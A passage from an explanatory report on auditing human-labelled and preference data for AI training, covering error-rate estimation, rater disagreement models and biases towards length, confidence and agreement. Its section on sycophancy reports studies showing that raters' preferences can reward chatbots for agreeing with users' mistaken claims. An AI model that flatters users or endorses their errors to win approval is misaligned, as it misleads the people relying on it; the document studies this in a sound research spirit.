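This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 12 errors. Wilson's method, which suits small counts, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 6.9% for the unflagged error rate. That is about 220 to 650 errors among unflagged labels, and an overall error rate of 4.2% to 8.5%. The flagged labels don't add to this uncertainty because the developer checked them all.

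If the developer had instead used the 800 checks on 100 random flagged labels and 700 random unflagged ones, the interval would have been about a third narrower, but the developer would have found only about 68 errors to correct instead of 212. The better choice depends on whether the developer mainly wants to repair this dataset or to learn how reliable the raters are.

The rechecker's mistakes have a large effect on the estimate for the unflagged group, because each error in the sample stands for about 32 labels. If the rechecker wrongly rejects 1% of correct labels, about three of the 12 errors are false, and removing them lowers the estimate from 380 to about 290. Checking those 12 labels again would take very little time. The rechecker also shouldn't know which labels the program flagged, since people are more likely to find fault with a label they know was flagged. Mixing the 300 random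 labels with the 500 flagged ones would hide which were which.

### What does each remedy assume?

An auditor can deal with selective checking in three main ways. The results in the table refer to the same 10,000 labels.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random check of unflagged labels | The sample really is random, and the recheck is accurate | 5.8% wrong (4.2% to 8.5%) |
| Weighting by the chance of being checked | Every label had some chance of a check, and the auditor knows that chance | 5.8%, if the auditor uses the same random check |
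| Bounds from the flagged labels alone | Only that the recheck of the flagged labels is accurate | Between 2% and 97% |

**Random checks** need the least guesswork, but a small one can be falsely reassuring. If a random sample of 30 unflagged labels contains no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, which would mean over 900 wrong labels. If a sample of 300 contains none, the rate could be about 1%. The sample must also be random in practice. If the rechecker skips the longest conversations, the sample can't show how accurate the labels on those are.

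**Weighting** counts each error as one divided by the chance that its label would be checked, so that it also represents similar labels that nobody checked. Flagged labels were certain to be checked, so each error among them counts once. Unflagged labels had a chance of 300 in 9,500, so each error among them counts 31.7 times, and the 12 errors found again give an estimate of 380. The method is more useful when the chances vary. If software randomly checks 25% of labels on medical questions and 5% of the rest, each medical error it finds counts four times and each other error 20 times. However, an error that had a tiny chance of being checked gets a very large weight, so finding just one can greatly change the estimate.

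Weighting can fail badly if the auditor has to guess afterwards how likely each label was to be checked. Suppose 50 of 1,000 medical labels are wrong, and the auditor checks only the 200 that raters dispute, which include 30 of the wrong ones. Because raters disputed one label in five, the auditor might count each of the 30 errors five times and estimate 150, three times the true number. This calculation assumes that correct and wrong labels were equally likely to be disputed, but raters disputed labels because they looked wrong. Mistakes that all the raters share lead to an undercount instead, since nobody disputes them and weighting can't recover errors that had no chance of being checked.

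**Bounds** on the error rate can be calculated without assuming anything about the unchecked labels, but they are then often too wide to be useful. In the example, the 9,500 unflagged labels might all be right or all be wrong. If the auditor assumes that flagged labels are at least as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones, the upper limit on the error rate falls from 97% to 40%. The NBA's reports give a tighter limit because they list every foul call and at least some of the missed fouls.

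If an overseer approves faulty code, users may eventually run into the fault, but if the overseer rejects sound code, nobody runs it and the mistake may never be discovered. An audit based on later failures will therefore find misses but no false alarms, and will make strict overseers look better than they are. The developer could look for false alarms by sending a random sample of rejected work to a second reviewer.

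An auditor can also calculate what error rate among the unflagged labels would change the developer's decision. Suppose the developer will use the 10,000 labels only if at most 5% are wrong. Since 200 errors have already been found, the 9,500 unflagged labels can contain at most 300 more, a rate of about 3.2%. The random check put the rate at 4%, but its interval of 2.3% to 6.9% includes 3.2%, so the dataset could still meet the target. If the true rate is 4%, the developer would have to check roughly 1,700 unflagged labels to be reasonably sure that the dataset misses the target. Correcting the 200 known errors takes much less work and would lower the dataset's estimated error rate to 3.8%.

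## When two raters disagree, is one of them wrong?

The audit of 10,000 labels counted a label as wrong whenever the rechecker rejected it. That is reasonable if the rechecker can look up the answer, but many labels have no answer to look up. When two people disagree on one of these, one of them may have made a mistake, or the instructions may allow both answers. Counting every disagreement as an error therefore makes raters look less reliable than they are, though an auditor who dismisses them all as differences of opinion can't identify careless raters.

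### Five reasons for the same label

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their 80-year-old father insists on driving, and asks how to stop him. The chatbot suggests talking to him, booking a driving assessment and, if he fails it, telling the licensing authority. Raters must mark this answer "good" or "poor" for accuracy and usefulness, ignoring its length. Five of six raters mark it "poor".

| | Why this rater chose "poor" | Source of the difference |
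|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Meant to click "good" | A slip |
| Rater 2 | Found the answer too long | A misread instruction |
| Rater 3 | Thought the user had to stop him tonight, so an assessment would come too late | An ambiguous item |
| Rater 4 | Believes a competent adult should decide for himself | A different value judgment |
| Rater 5 | Had no view, but the software required an answer | No real preference |

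Rater 6 chose "good" because the safety of other road users matters most. Raters 1 and 2 made errors. Raters 3 and 4 legitimately disagree with Rater 6, since the instructions don't specify how to read the question or how to weigh safety against independence. Rater 5 fits neither description, because Rater 5 had no view that the label could represent correctly or incorrectly.

A majority vote would record the answer as poor by five to one, although only two of the five raters who called it poor had a reason that the instructions allow. Their five labels are identical, so an auditor can tell them apart only by learning the raters' reasons or asking them again.

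### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label. The explanations carried no names. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation.

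In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprinted insert, and the second said that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither", because you can't infer the highest price from the lowest. A third thought the second sentence followed from the first, and a fourth thought the first contradicted it. The third and fourth annotators later rejected their own explanations, so their labels counted as errors. However, two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for "contradicts", so a majority vote among them would have kept that label.

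The annotators gave 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and 749 remained after they withdrew their mistakes. The other 129, or 15%, were errors by this definition. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per item, so a good deal of disagreement was left. The 15% isn't an estimate of the error rate in ordinary data, because the researchers drew the items from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

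The study also reports that annotators identified errors of their own on 188 items (37.6%). Only 129 labels failed, so the 188 items must include some where an annotator rejected one explanation for a label but the label passed because another explanation did.

This method can misclassify labels in both directions. Annotators read their colleagues' explanations while judging their own, so some may have been persuaded by a different view rather than noticing a mistake. And someone who has misunderstood the instructions will probably approve the same faulty reason twice. A review like this would catch Rater 1's slip, but Rater 2 would probably still object to the length.

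### Items, people and occasions

A developer may also want to know where the differences in a whole dataset come from. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues adapt a model from psychology and survey research:

observed label = true label + item effect + person effect + occasion effect

The model adds the effects of the item, the rater and the occasion on a hidden scale, then converts the sum into the chance of a correct label. To separate the three effects, several people have to label the same items more than once. If everyone gets a claim wrong both times, the item is probably hard or unclear. If a rater with medical training is right both times about vitamin D and bone fractures while another is wrong both times, the difference is between the raters. If someone labels a claim about Venus correctly one day and incorrectly on another, the cause is something about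 the occasion, such as tiredness or distraction.

In a second version of the model, each rater has an individual truth, which is the shared meaning of the item plus that person's stable interpretation of it. Two people might always disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each would be right by their own standard. A rater could still make an error, for example by clicking "offensive" for a comment they believe is inoffensive.

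Chew and colleagues fitted both versions to the VariErr data. They took the shared truth to be the label whose explanations received the most approval. When they fitted individual truths, they counted an error whenever an annotator rejected their own explanation.

| | Shared truth | Individual truths |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between items | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Variance between people | 0.09 | 1.41 |
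| Variance between occasions | 0.05 | Not estimated |
| Odds of an error on ambiguous items, compared with other items | 9.05 times | 0.68 times |

Annotators disagreed with the group's label far more often on ambiguous items than on other items, but rejected their own reasons less often. This suggests that many of the disagreements were sincere readings of the text. But the definition of ambiguity partly accounts for both differences, because an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted explanations for more than one label.

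The figure for occasions is even weaker, because no annotator labelled the items again on a second day. Instead, the researchers scored each label in two ways, once by whether it matched the group's label and once taking the explanation into account. Measuring how much a person varies from day to day would require the repeated items described earlier.

Chew and colleagues tested which version fits better by modelling the chance that one annotator would accept another's explanation. That chance was typically about 91%. Acceptance should depend mainly on the item if there is one shared truth, whereas if truths are individual, it should depend more on the annotators and on whether a particular pair tends to agree. The last column below gives their estimates as percentages.

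| Source of variation | Variance | Acceptance when this source is one standard deviation less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| The person judging the explanation | 1.16 | 76% |
| The item | 0.94 | 78% |
| The particular pair of people | 0.23 | 86% |
| The person who wrote the explanation | 0.02 | 89% |

The researchers conclude that individual truths describe the data better, but the evidence is mixed. Items account for about four times as much variance as pairs do. The largest component shows that some judges were stricter than others, but they may have differed in their threshold for accepting an explanation, not in how they understood the sentences. The pair effect is the most direct sign of shared interpretations, but the researchers acknowledge that two people may also agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. All these estimates also come from only four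 annotators. The results support keeping some disagreements in the data, but not giving up on a common answer for every item.

### When raters check one another

Most projects have several labels for each item but no second round. Developers can combine these labels with a model that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 for inferring patients' true responses from recorded answers. The model estimates both the right answers and each rater's reliability, which it represents as a "confusion matrix", a table of how often the rater gives each label when a particular answer is true. The calculation usually starts from the majority vote, then alternates between estimating the raters' matrices and re-estimating the right answers.

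1. Treat the current answers as correct and fill in each rater's table. If a rater rejected 30 of the 40 responses currently counted as faulty, their hit rate is 75%.
2. Use the tables to work out the answers again, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. With three raters, the second step uses this formula:

P(faulty, given the labels) ∝ share of responses that are faulty × P(label 1 if faulty) × P(label 2 if faulty) × P(label 3 if faulty)

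The model does the same for "sound" and scales the two results to add up to 100%. Suppose half of all responses are faulty, two raters are right 60% of the time, and a third is right 95% of the time. The first two call a response sound and the third calls it faulty. The shares of faulty and sound responses are equal, so they cancel out. That leaves 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152 for "faulty" and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 for "sound". The response therefore has an 89% probability of being faulty, so the model labels it faulty despite the majority vote. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the method does better than majority voting when annotators have different patterns of error.

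Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and describes the model as "a simplified version of reality". In the invented example below, Raters A and B both believe confidently stated mistakes, while Rater C checks the facts and is always right.

| Responses | Number | Raters A and B | Rater C |
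|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 60 | Sound | Sound |
| Obvious mistake | 20 | Faulty | Faulty |
| Confident mistake | 20 | Sound | Faulty |

The majority vote counts 80 responses as sound and 20 as faulty. Compared with that vote, A and B look perfect in the first step, while C seems to have rejected 20 of 80 sound responses, a false alarm rate of 25%. In the second step, the model calculates the probability that the disputed responses are faulty. They could be faulty only if A and B had missed a fault, and the first step estimated that A and B never do, so the probability is zero. The estimates stay the same and the calculation stops. The model rates only C as unreliable, although A and B missed half of the faults.

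More labels of the same kind would not help, because these wrong estimates reproduce the observed labels exactly and the true values don't. If A and B each missed half of the 40 faults independently, they would disagree on about 20 of them, but they never disagree.

A few expert checks may not be enough. Suppose an expert examines five of the 20 disputed responses and finds all five faulty. If the developer fixes those five labels and reruns the model, the model still gives each of the other 15 only an 11% chance of being faulty, because it still treats A and B's matching ratings as two separate pieces of evidence. The developer would do better to have the expert check the other 15 too.

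The basic model also ignores how hard each item is, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. An extension called GLAD makes the chance of a correct label depend on both the rater's ability and the item's difficulty. But it still treats the raters' remaining errors as independent, so it has no term for a belief that A and B share.

### Does every rater have a preference?

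In the Dawid–Skene model, each item has a true label, and in the individual-truth model, each rater has a view. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether every rater does. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response: "non-attitudes", where the person has no view; "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind; and "measurement artifacts", such as a high score from someone who didn't read the answer.

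They propose four tests of whether a rater is consistent:

- The rater judges the same item at two different times.
- The rater judges two versions of an item that differ only in wording.
- The rater compares the same two answers in the opposite order.
- The rater judges different items that involve the same value.

For the first test, the researchers searched PRISM for people who had rated the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases. One person had given the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

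These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depended on their judgment of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They counted all 18 cases of greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a reason to prefer one score. But a rater might have scored a greeting lower after seeing a better one, or been annoyed to receive it in the middle of a conversation.

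The second test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. Two questions about finding security flaws in an app received average scores of 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. Two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65. A gap between averages may come from the wording, but many annotators may also have seen a real difference between the prompts.

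The study's best-known result is that the majority harm label changed for 18.6% of prompts after the researchers filtered out inconsistent annotators. They compared simulated five-person panels drawn from all annotators with panels drawn only from the more consistent half. According to the appendix, the label changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines both counts, filtering changed only about 11% of the labels. According to the abstract, filtering also shifted average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

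The filter measured how much a person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, relative to how much they varied among random prompts. It didn't use repeated ratings either. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 90 could therefore seem less consistent than someone who gives both 90, even if the first person has a clear view of each. Annotators who scored as less consistent also tended to see less harm, so the filter may have removed a more permissive view along with careless answers.

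A rater who is really inconsistent may still have a view. A person might slightly prefer one answer and choose it 75% of the time. If the occasions are independent, that person will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for someone who guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a weak preference can be useful for training, and recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator to estimate consistency. But with 20 repeats, the estimate typically varies by about 11 percentage points by chance, so an auditor could easily mistake a weak preference for none.

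Consistent ratings can be misleading too. Rater 2, who objects to long answers, might pass all four tests. The researchers therefore recommend interviews and comparisons between groups to find raters who consistently apply a different meaning of "helpful" from everyone else.

### How much disagreement is error?

The most detailed evidence on preference data comes from a 2024 paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. *Diverging Preferences* examined two datasets of paired answers: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs each judged by four people, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 each judged by three to five. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if people disagreed about which answer was better, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this measure, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed, or about 31% of the two combined.

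To find out why, the researchers examined 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three researchers independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (a kappa of just under 0.6). The percentages below cover only some of the ten causes, and they can overlap because a pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
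|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Personal taste in creative writing and similar work | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity or unclear requests influenced over 75% of them. Xu, Santosh and Plank, who argue for preserving disagreement in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, restate this to say that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are "pure annotation error".

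The original study doesn't establish that one of the raters is wrong when two disagree. Its "errors" category covers faults in the AI's answers, such as false statements or garbled text. Raters may disagree about such an answer because one of them missed the fault, which is a rater's error. They may also have noticed the same fault but differed on how serious it was, which may not be an error. The study's list of causes has no category for raters' slips or misread instructions. The researchers also assigned the causes by reading the answers, without asking the original raters. If a rater clicked the wrong button and the two answers differed in length, the researchers could easily have attributed the disagreement to length.

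The study shows that a reader can find a plausible reason for most disagreements, which is a good argument against treating the minority's label as a mistake by default. To find out how often raters actually made mistakes, researchers would have to ask them again, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could recognise disputed pairs. Given one disputed and one undisputed pair chosen at random, a standard Bradley–Terry model gave the disputed pair the smaller score gap just under half the time, no better than guessing. A model that predicted both an average score and how much people's opinions would vary identified the disputed pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting which answer people preferred. Individual labels can therefore be useful for training, but a developer who stores only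 the majority vote can't use them.

### How to classify a disputed label

Whether a disagreement is likely to be an error depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish tasks with directly observable answers, such as counting words, from those that draw on people's experience and beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. A disagreement about a word count nearly always means that somebody miscounted. Raters can reasonably disagree about whether language is sexist, and stricter definitions may lead them to agree on a poor answer. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study whose detailed rules for classifying television violence put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

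On a rating scale, the size of the gap between two ratings can help an auditor decide which disagreements to examine first. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes labels one step from the reference answer from those two or more steps away. One-step differences often reflect an unclear boundary between categories, while larger ones more often suggest a misunderstanding. This is only a rough guide, since people with different values may sincerely choose opposite ends of a scale.

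For each disputed label, the auditor can take the following steps in order.

1. Look for a fact that settles the matter. If the chatbot gave the wrong telephone number for the licensing authority, a rater who marked the number as correct made an error, however many others agreed.
2. Show the item to each rater again after a few days, without any of the earlier labels or reasons, and ask for a label and a one-sentence explanation. Allow "cannot judge" as an answer. If a rater changes the label and says the first was a misclick, as Rater 1 would, record a slip.
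3. Compare each explanation with the instructions. Rater 2's objection to the length contradicts them, so record a misread instruction. If many raters misread it in the same way, rewrite the instruction before blaming them.
4. Ask what each rater took the item to mean, then spell out the intended meaning and ask for another label. If Rater 3 switches to "good" on learning that the father isn't driving tonight, the item was ambiguous, and the first label was valid for the original wording.
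5. If raters understand the item in the same way but still differ for reasons that the instructions allow, as Raters 4 and 6 do, record a difference in values and keep both labels.
6. If a rater answers "cannot judge", or keeps changing the label without a new reason, record that they have no settled view on the item. One change isn't enough, because a weak preference can also produce it.

Some labels should remain unresolved. The rater may have left the project or forgotten why they chose a label, and an explanation such as "not helpful" could fit several of the categories. If the developer still needs a single decision, such as whether a chatbot should give this advice, someone responsible for the policy can make it and record the opposing view. Xu, Santosh and Plank compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions. The decision determines what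 the chatbot does from then on, but it doesn't make the earlier labels wrong.

The auditor should report unresolved labels separately instead of settling them by majority vote. If 40 of 1,000 labels are clear errors and another 30 remain unresolved, the error rate is between 4% and 7%. A developer who can accept an 8% error rate doesn't need to investigate those 30 further, but one whose limit is 5% does.

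## How can the people who supply preference data be audited?

A developer who wants to know how often raters err, and whether they favour longer or more flattering answers, has to design the test before the raters start work, because reviewing disputed labels misses the mistakes that nobody disputes. Most of the design can come from the studies of sports officials, with known-answer items replacing the tracking system as the standard for judging errors.

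### Building the test

1. Write down what counts as the right choice. If the guidelines tell raters to ignore length when two answers contain the same information, a preference for padding is an error. If they don't mention length, it may be legitimate taste.
2. Prepare known-answer items that look like ordinary work. Use real prompts and real model answers, and plant a fault in one answer of each pair. Then ask a few colleagues to pick out the test items from a mixed batch. If they do better than guessing, raters could too.
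3. Add matched pairs, like the British and Indian English ones described earlier, for each feature that should not matter.
4. Randomise which items each rater receives, when they arrive, which answer appears first and which version of a matched pair the rater sees.
5. Estimate errors with separate terms for the rater, the item and the feature.
6. Recheck the answer key. If most of the best raters fail an item, the answer on file may be wrong.

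Matched pairs are the hardest part to get right, because changing one feature often changes another.

| Feature | How to vary it | What could spoil the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Repeat points without adding any | The longer version explains something better |
| Confidence | Write "it is" in one version and "I think it is" in the other | The facts are uncertain, so caution is a merit |
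| Dialect | Put the same content in two varieties of English | The rewriting changes the meaning or tone |
| Agreement with the reader | Keep both answers and change only the belief that the user states | An answer that ignores the user's belief is less helpful |

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) used this approach on reward models, comparing their scores for paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. A developer could show raters similar pairs.

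Even carefully made items can contain an unintended clue to the right answer. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model answered 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, following instructions to be more or less thorough, precise and clear. Practising lawyers then compared the answers and chose the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. But the higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so a rater who always chose the longer answer would have scored far higher than the lawyers.

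An auditor should also check that a pair varies the intended feature. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,298 messages that each used an assigned tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, to press a model to agree. They gave 210 of these messages to two automated judges without revealing the tactic. Both judges detected the assigned tactic in 75.7% of the messages but agreed that it was the dominant tactic in only 23.3%.

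### Separating the rater, the item and the feature

A rater who fails many items may be careless, may have received hard items, or may be reacting to an irrelevant feature. The following model separates these explanations:

log-odds of a correct choice = rater's ability − item's difficulty + (β + rater's own deviation) × x

Here x is 1 if the feature favours the better answer, −1 if it favours the worse one, and 0 if the two answers are equal in that respect. The coefficient β is the feature's average effect on all raters, and the deviation is how much more or less it affects this rater. The method uses the same logic as the regressions for umpires and players of the same race, except that the auditor knows the right answer and controls the feature.

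Suppose a rater's ability exceeds an item's difficulty by 1.5 in log-odds, and the rater's preference for length adds 0.5 when the better answer is longer and subtracts 0.5 when it is shorter. The rater then chooses the better answer 88% of the time when it is longer and 73% of the time when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, an auditor who leaves out the feature term would find that the rater is right about 81% of the time, and could mistake the preference for length for ordinary noise.

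### How many checked items does each rater need?

To distinguish a rater who errs on 5% of items from one who errs on 10%, an auditor needs about 430 checked items from each. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With p₁ and p₂ as the two error rates, the approximate formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If one task in 20 is a known-answer item, each rater has to complete about 8,600 tasks before two raters can be compared, which takes 86 working days at 100 pairs a day. Comparing a rater with a fixed limit of 5% takes about 185 known-answer items instead of 430, because the limit has no sampling error.

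Many projects will have far fewer checks per person, so their rankings of raters will mostly reflect luck. If 100 raters all have a true error rate of 8% and each has 50 checked items, the worst will probably show an error rate of 18% or more, and the best will probably show no errors.

This is why an auditor should pull each person's estimate towards the average, the partial pooling that Gelman recommended for basketball referees. The weight on a rater's own figure is

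weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance)

Suppose the average error rate is 8%, and raters' true rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points. One rater makes 8 errors in 50 items and another makes 64 in 400, so both have an observed rate of 16%. The first rater's observed rate gets a weight of 0.38, with the rest on the average, so the pooled estimate is 11%. The second rater's gets a weight of 0.83, so the estimate is 14.6%. If raters' true rates did not differ, the weight would be zero and the best estimate for every rater would be 8%.

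Pooling can also hide a poor rater who has done little work. A pooled estimate of 11% from 50 items is therefore a reason to check more of that person's items, and doesn't show that they are competent. Specialists given harder work should have their own average, since pulling their estimates towards the average for generalists would be misleading.

An auditor who tests many raters will probably flag some unbiased ones by chance. If 100 unbiased raters are tested at the 5% level, about five will fail, and the probability that at least one fails is over 99%. If ten of the 100 are biased and the test detects 80% of them, it will flag about eight biased raters and four or five unbiased ones, so more than a third of the accusations would be false.

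One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 100, which keeps the chance of any false accusation below 5%. However, distinguishing an error rate of 5% from one of 10% then takes over 1,000 items per rater. Testing the flagged raters again on fresh items usually takes fewer items. On average, about 0.2 unbiased raters and six of the ten biased ones would fail both tests.

A bias shared across the workforce is much easier to detect than one rater's bias. If two answers are equally good, an unbiased rater should choose the longer one half the time. An auditor would need about 190 pairs to show that one rater chooses it 60% of the time. But with 20 pairs from each of 100 raters, the auditor could detect an average of about 54%, even if individual raters' tendencies had a standard deviation of ten percentage points. An audit can therefore give useful results about the dataset well before there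 is enough evidence to show that any one rater is biased.

### Do raters prefer answers that agree with the user?

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear instead of what is true. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined whether human raters' choices encourage this behaviour. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected raters' choices.

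No feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, but raters also favoured truthful answers. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. The regression could not show that raters were wrong to favour agreement, because users are often right.

Sharma and colleagues ran a second test based on 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of answers, one of which persuasively endorsed a misconception while the other corrected it and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The pairs were in effect known-answer items, so choosing the endorsement was an error.

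In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended the first kind of analysis to three datasets. They used a language model to label whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The labels matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test examples. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the claim, minus the share in which they preferred the other answer.

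| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap, all claims** | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| **Gap, valid factual claims** | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| **Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims** | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

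When two answers differed in how much they agreed with the user, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is more worrying. Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own prompts, whereas the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF only imagined having written the requests. Community Alignment sampled people in five countries to study differences in values.

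*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share any mistake in it. The contrast between the datasets fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. A developer could test the conjecture properly by giving a random half of each rater's prompts to someone else to judge.

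Experiments with users support the same conclusion, but they measure approval rather than accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the same model. In one study 200 participants discussed policy questions, and in another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. On a separate benchmark, where a simulated user pressed for wrong answers, that version had been right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

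The participants made no mistake, since policy questions have no answer key and nobody asked them to rate accuracy. But a developer who used such ratings as a training signal would reward the less accurate versions. Users rated the two deliberately sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

### How much do length and confidence matter?

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers averaged about 956 characters and rejected answers about 940. This small difference doesn't show how raters react to length, since the longer answer may be better in some pairs and worse in others.

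Yang and colleagues tested length more directly. In each of 300 pairs of answers, they replaced the weaker answer with a new one that was longer than the better answer. If the better answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the replacement had about 2,600. Twelve of their lawyers returned to judge the new pairs. The lawyers had chosen the better answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but chose it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

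The researchers separated the effect of length (L) from that of other differences in quality (Q) by assuming that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original preference above chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for L of 5.7 to 20.5 points. L may also include real quality, since the longer replacements could have contained useful analysis that the originals lacked. Padding the same answer without adding information would be a cleaner test, although good padding is hard to write.

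Confidence is just as hard to isolate. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 interactions with an AI system, which included correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with the correct answers and least satisfied with the refusals, so they preferred a definite but false answer to none. Yet they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. An auditor who asks raters only which answer they prefer would miss that they noticed this difference in accuracy, so it makes sense to ask about accuracy separately.

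A refusal also differs from a false answer in more than confidence, because it gives the user no information to use. The effect may not extend to ordinary preference data, where *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that refusal was not a strong factor in people's choices. A direct test would compare the same correct answer with and without "I think".

### Do a rater's identity and politics change the labels?

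Group differences in ratings are common, but their size depends on the task. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used a model with terms for participants and contexts. Conservatives rated answers as 27.9% more sensitive than liberals did, and men rated them as 18% less toxic than women did. (These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds.)

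In *PluriHarms*, liberal, male and more educated annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. But the demographic and psychological terms together, including their interactions, explained only about 7% of the variance. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that 550 raters' choices were stable across demographic groups, based on about 23,000 judgments of which action was preferable in everyday scenarios.

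None of these studies had correct answers to check the ratings against, so they can't show whether either side was wrong. Liberals and conservatives may legitimately disagree about what is harmful. A developer should therefore know the make-up of its rater workforce, but has no grounds to penalize raters because their group gives lower scores.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) comes closer to measuring error, because its annotators checked AI-generated labels for tables of emissions data, where a label can be plainly wrong. People with a more negative attitude to AI changed more labels, including some that were right, while people who liked AI left more mistakes uncorrected. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but they might not be with a better AI system, which would leave fewer mistakes to catch and more correct labels to spoil. The pattern looks like a difference in decision threshold, meaning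 how readily people change a label, and suggests that auditors should measure attitudes to AI as well as age, gender and politics.

### When a model learns what raters miss

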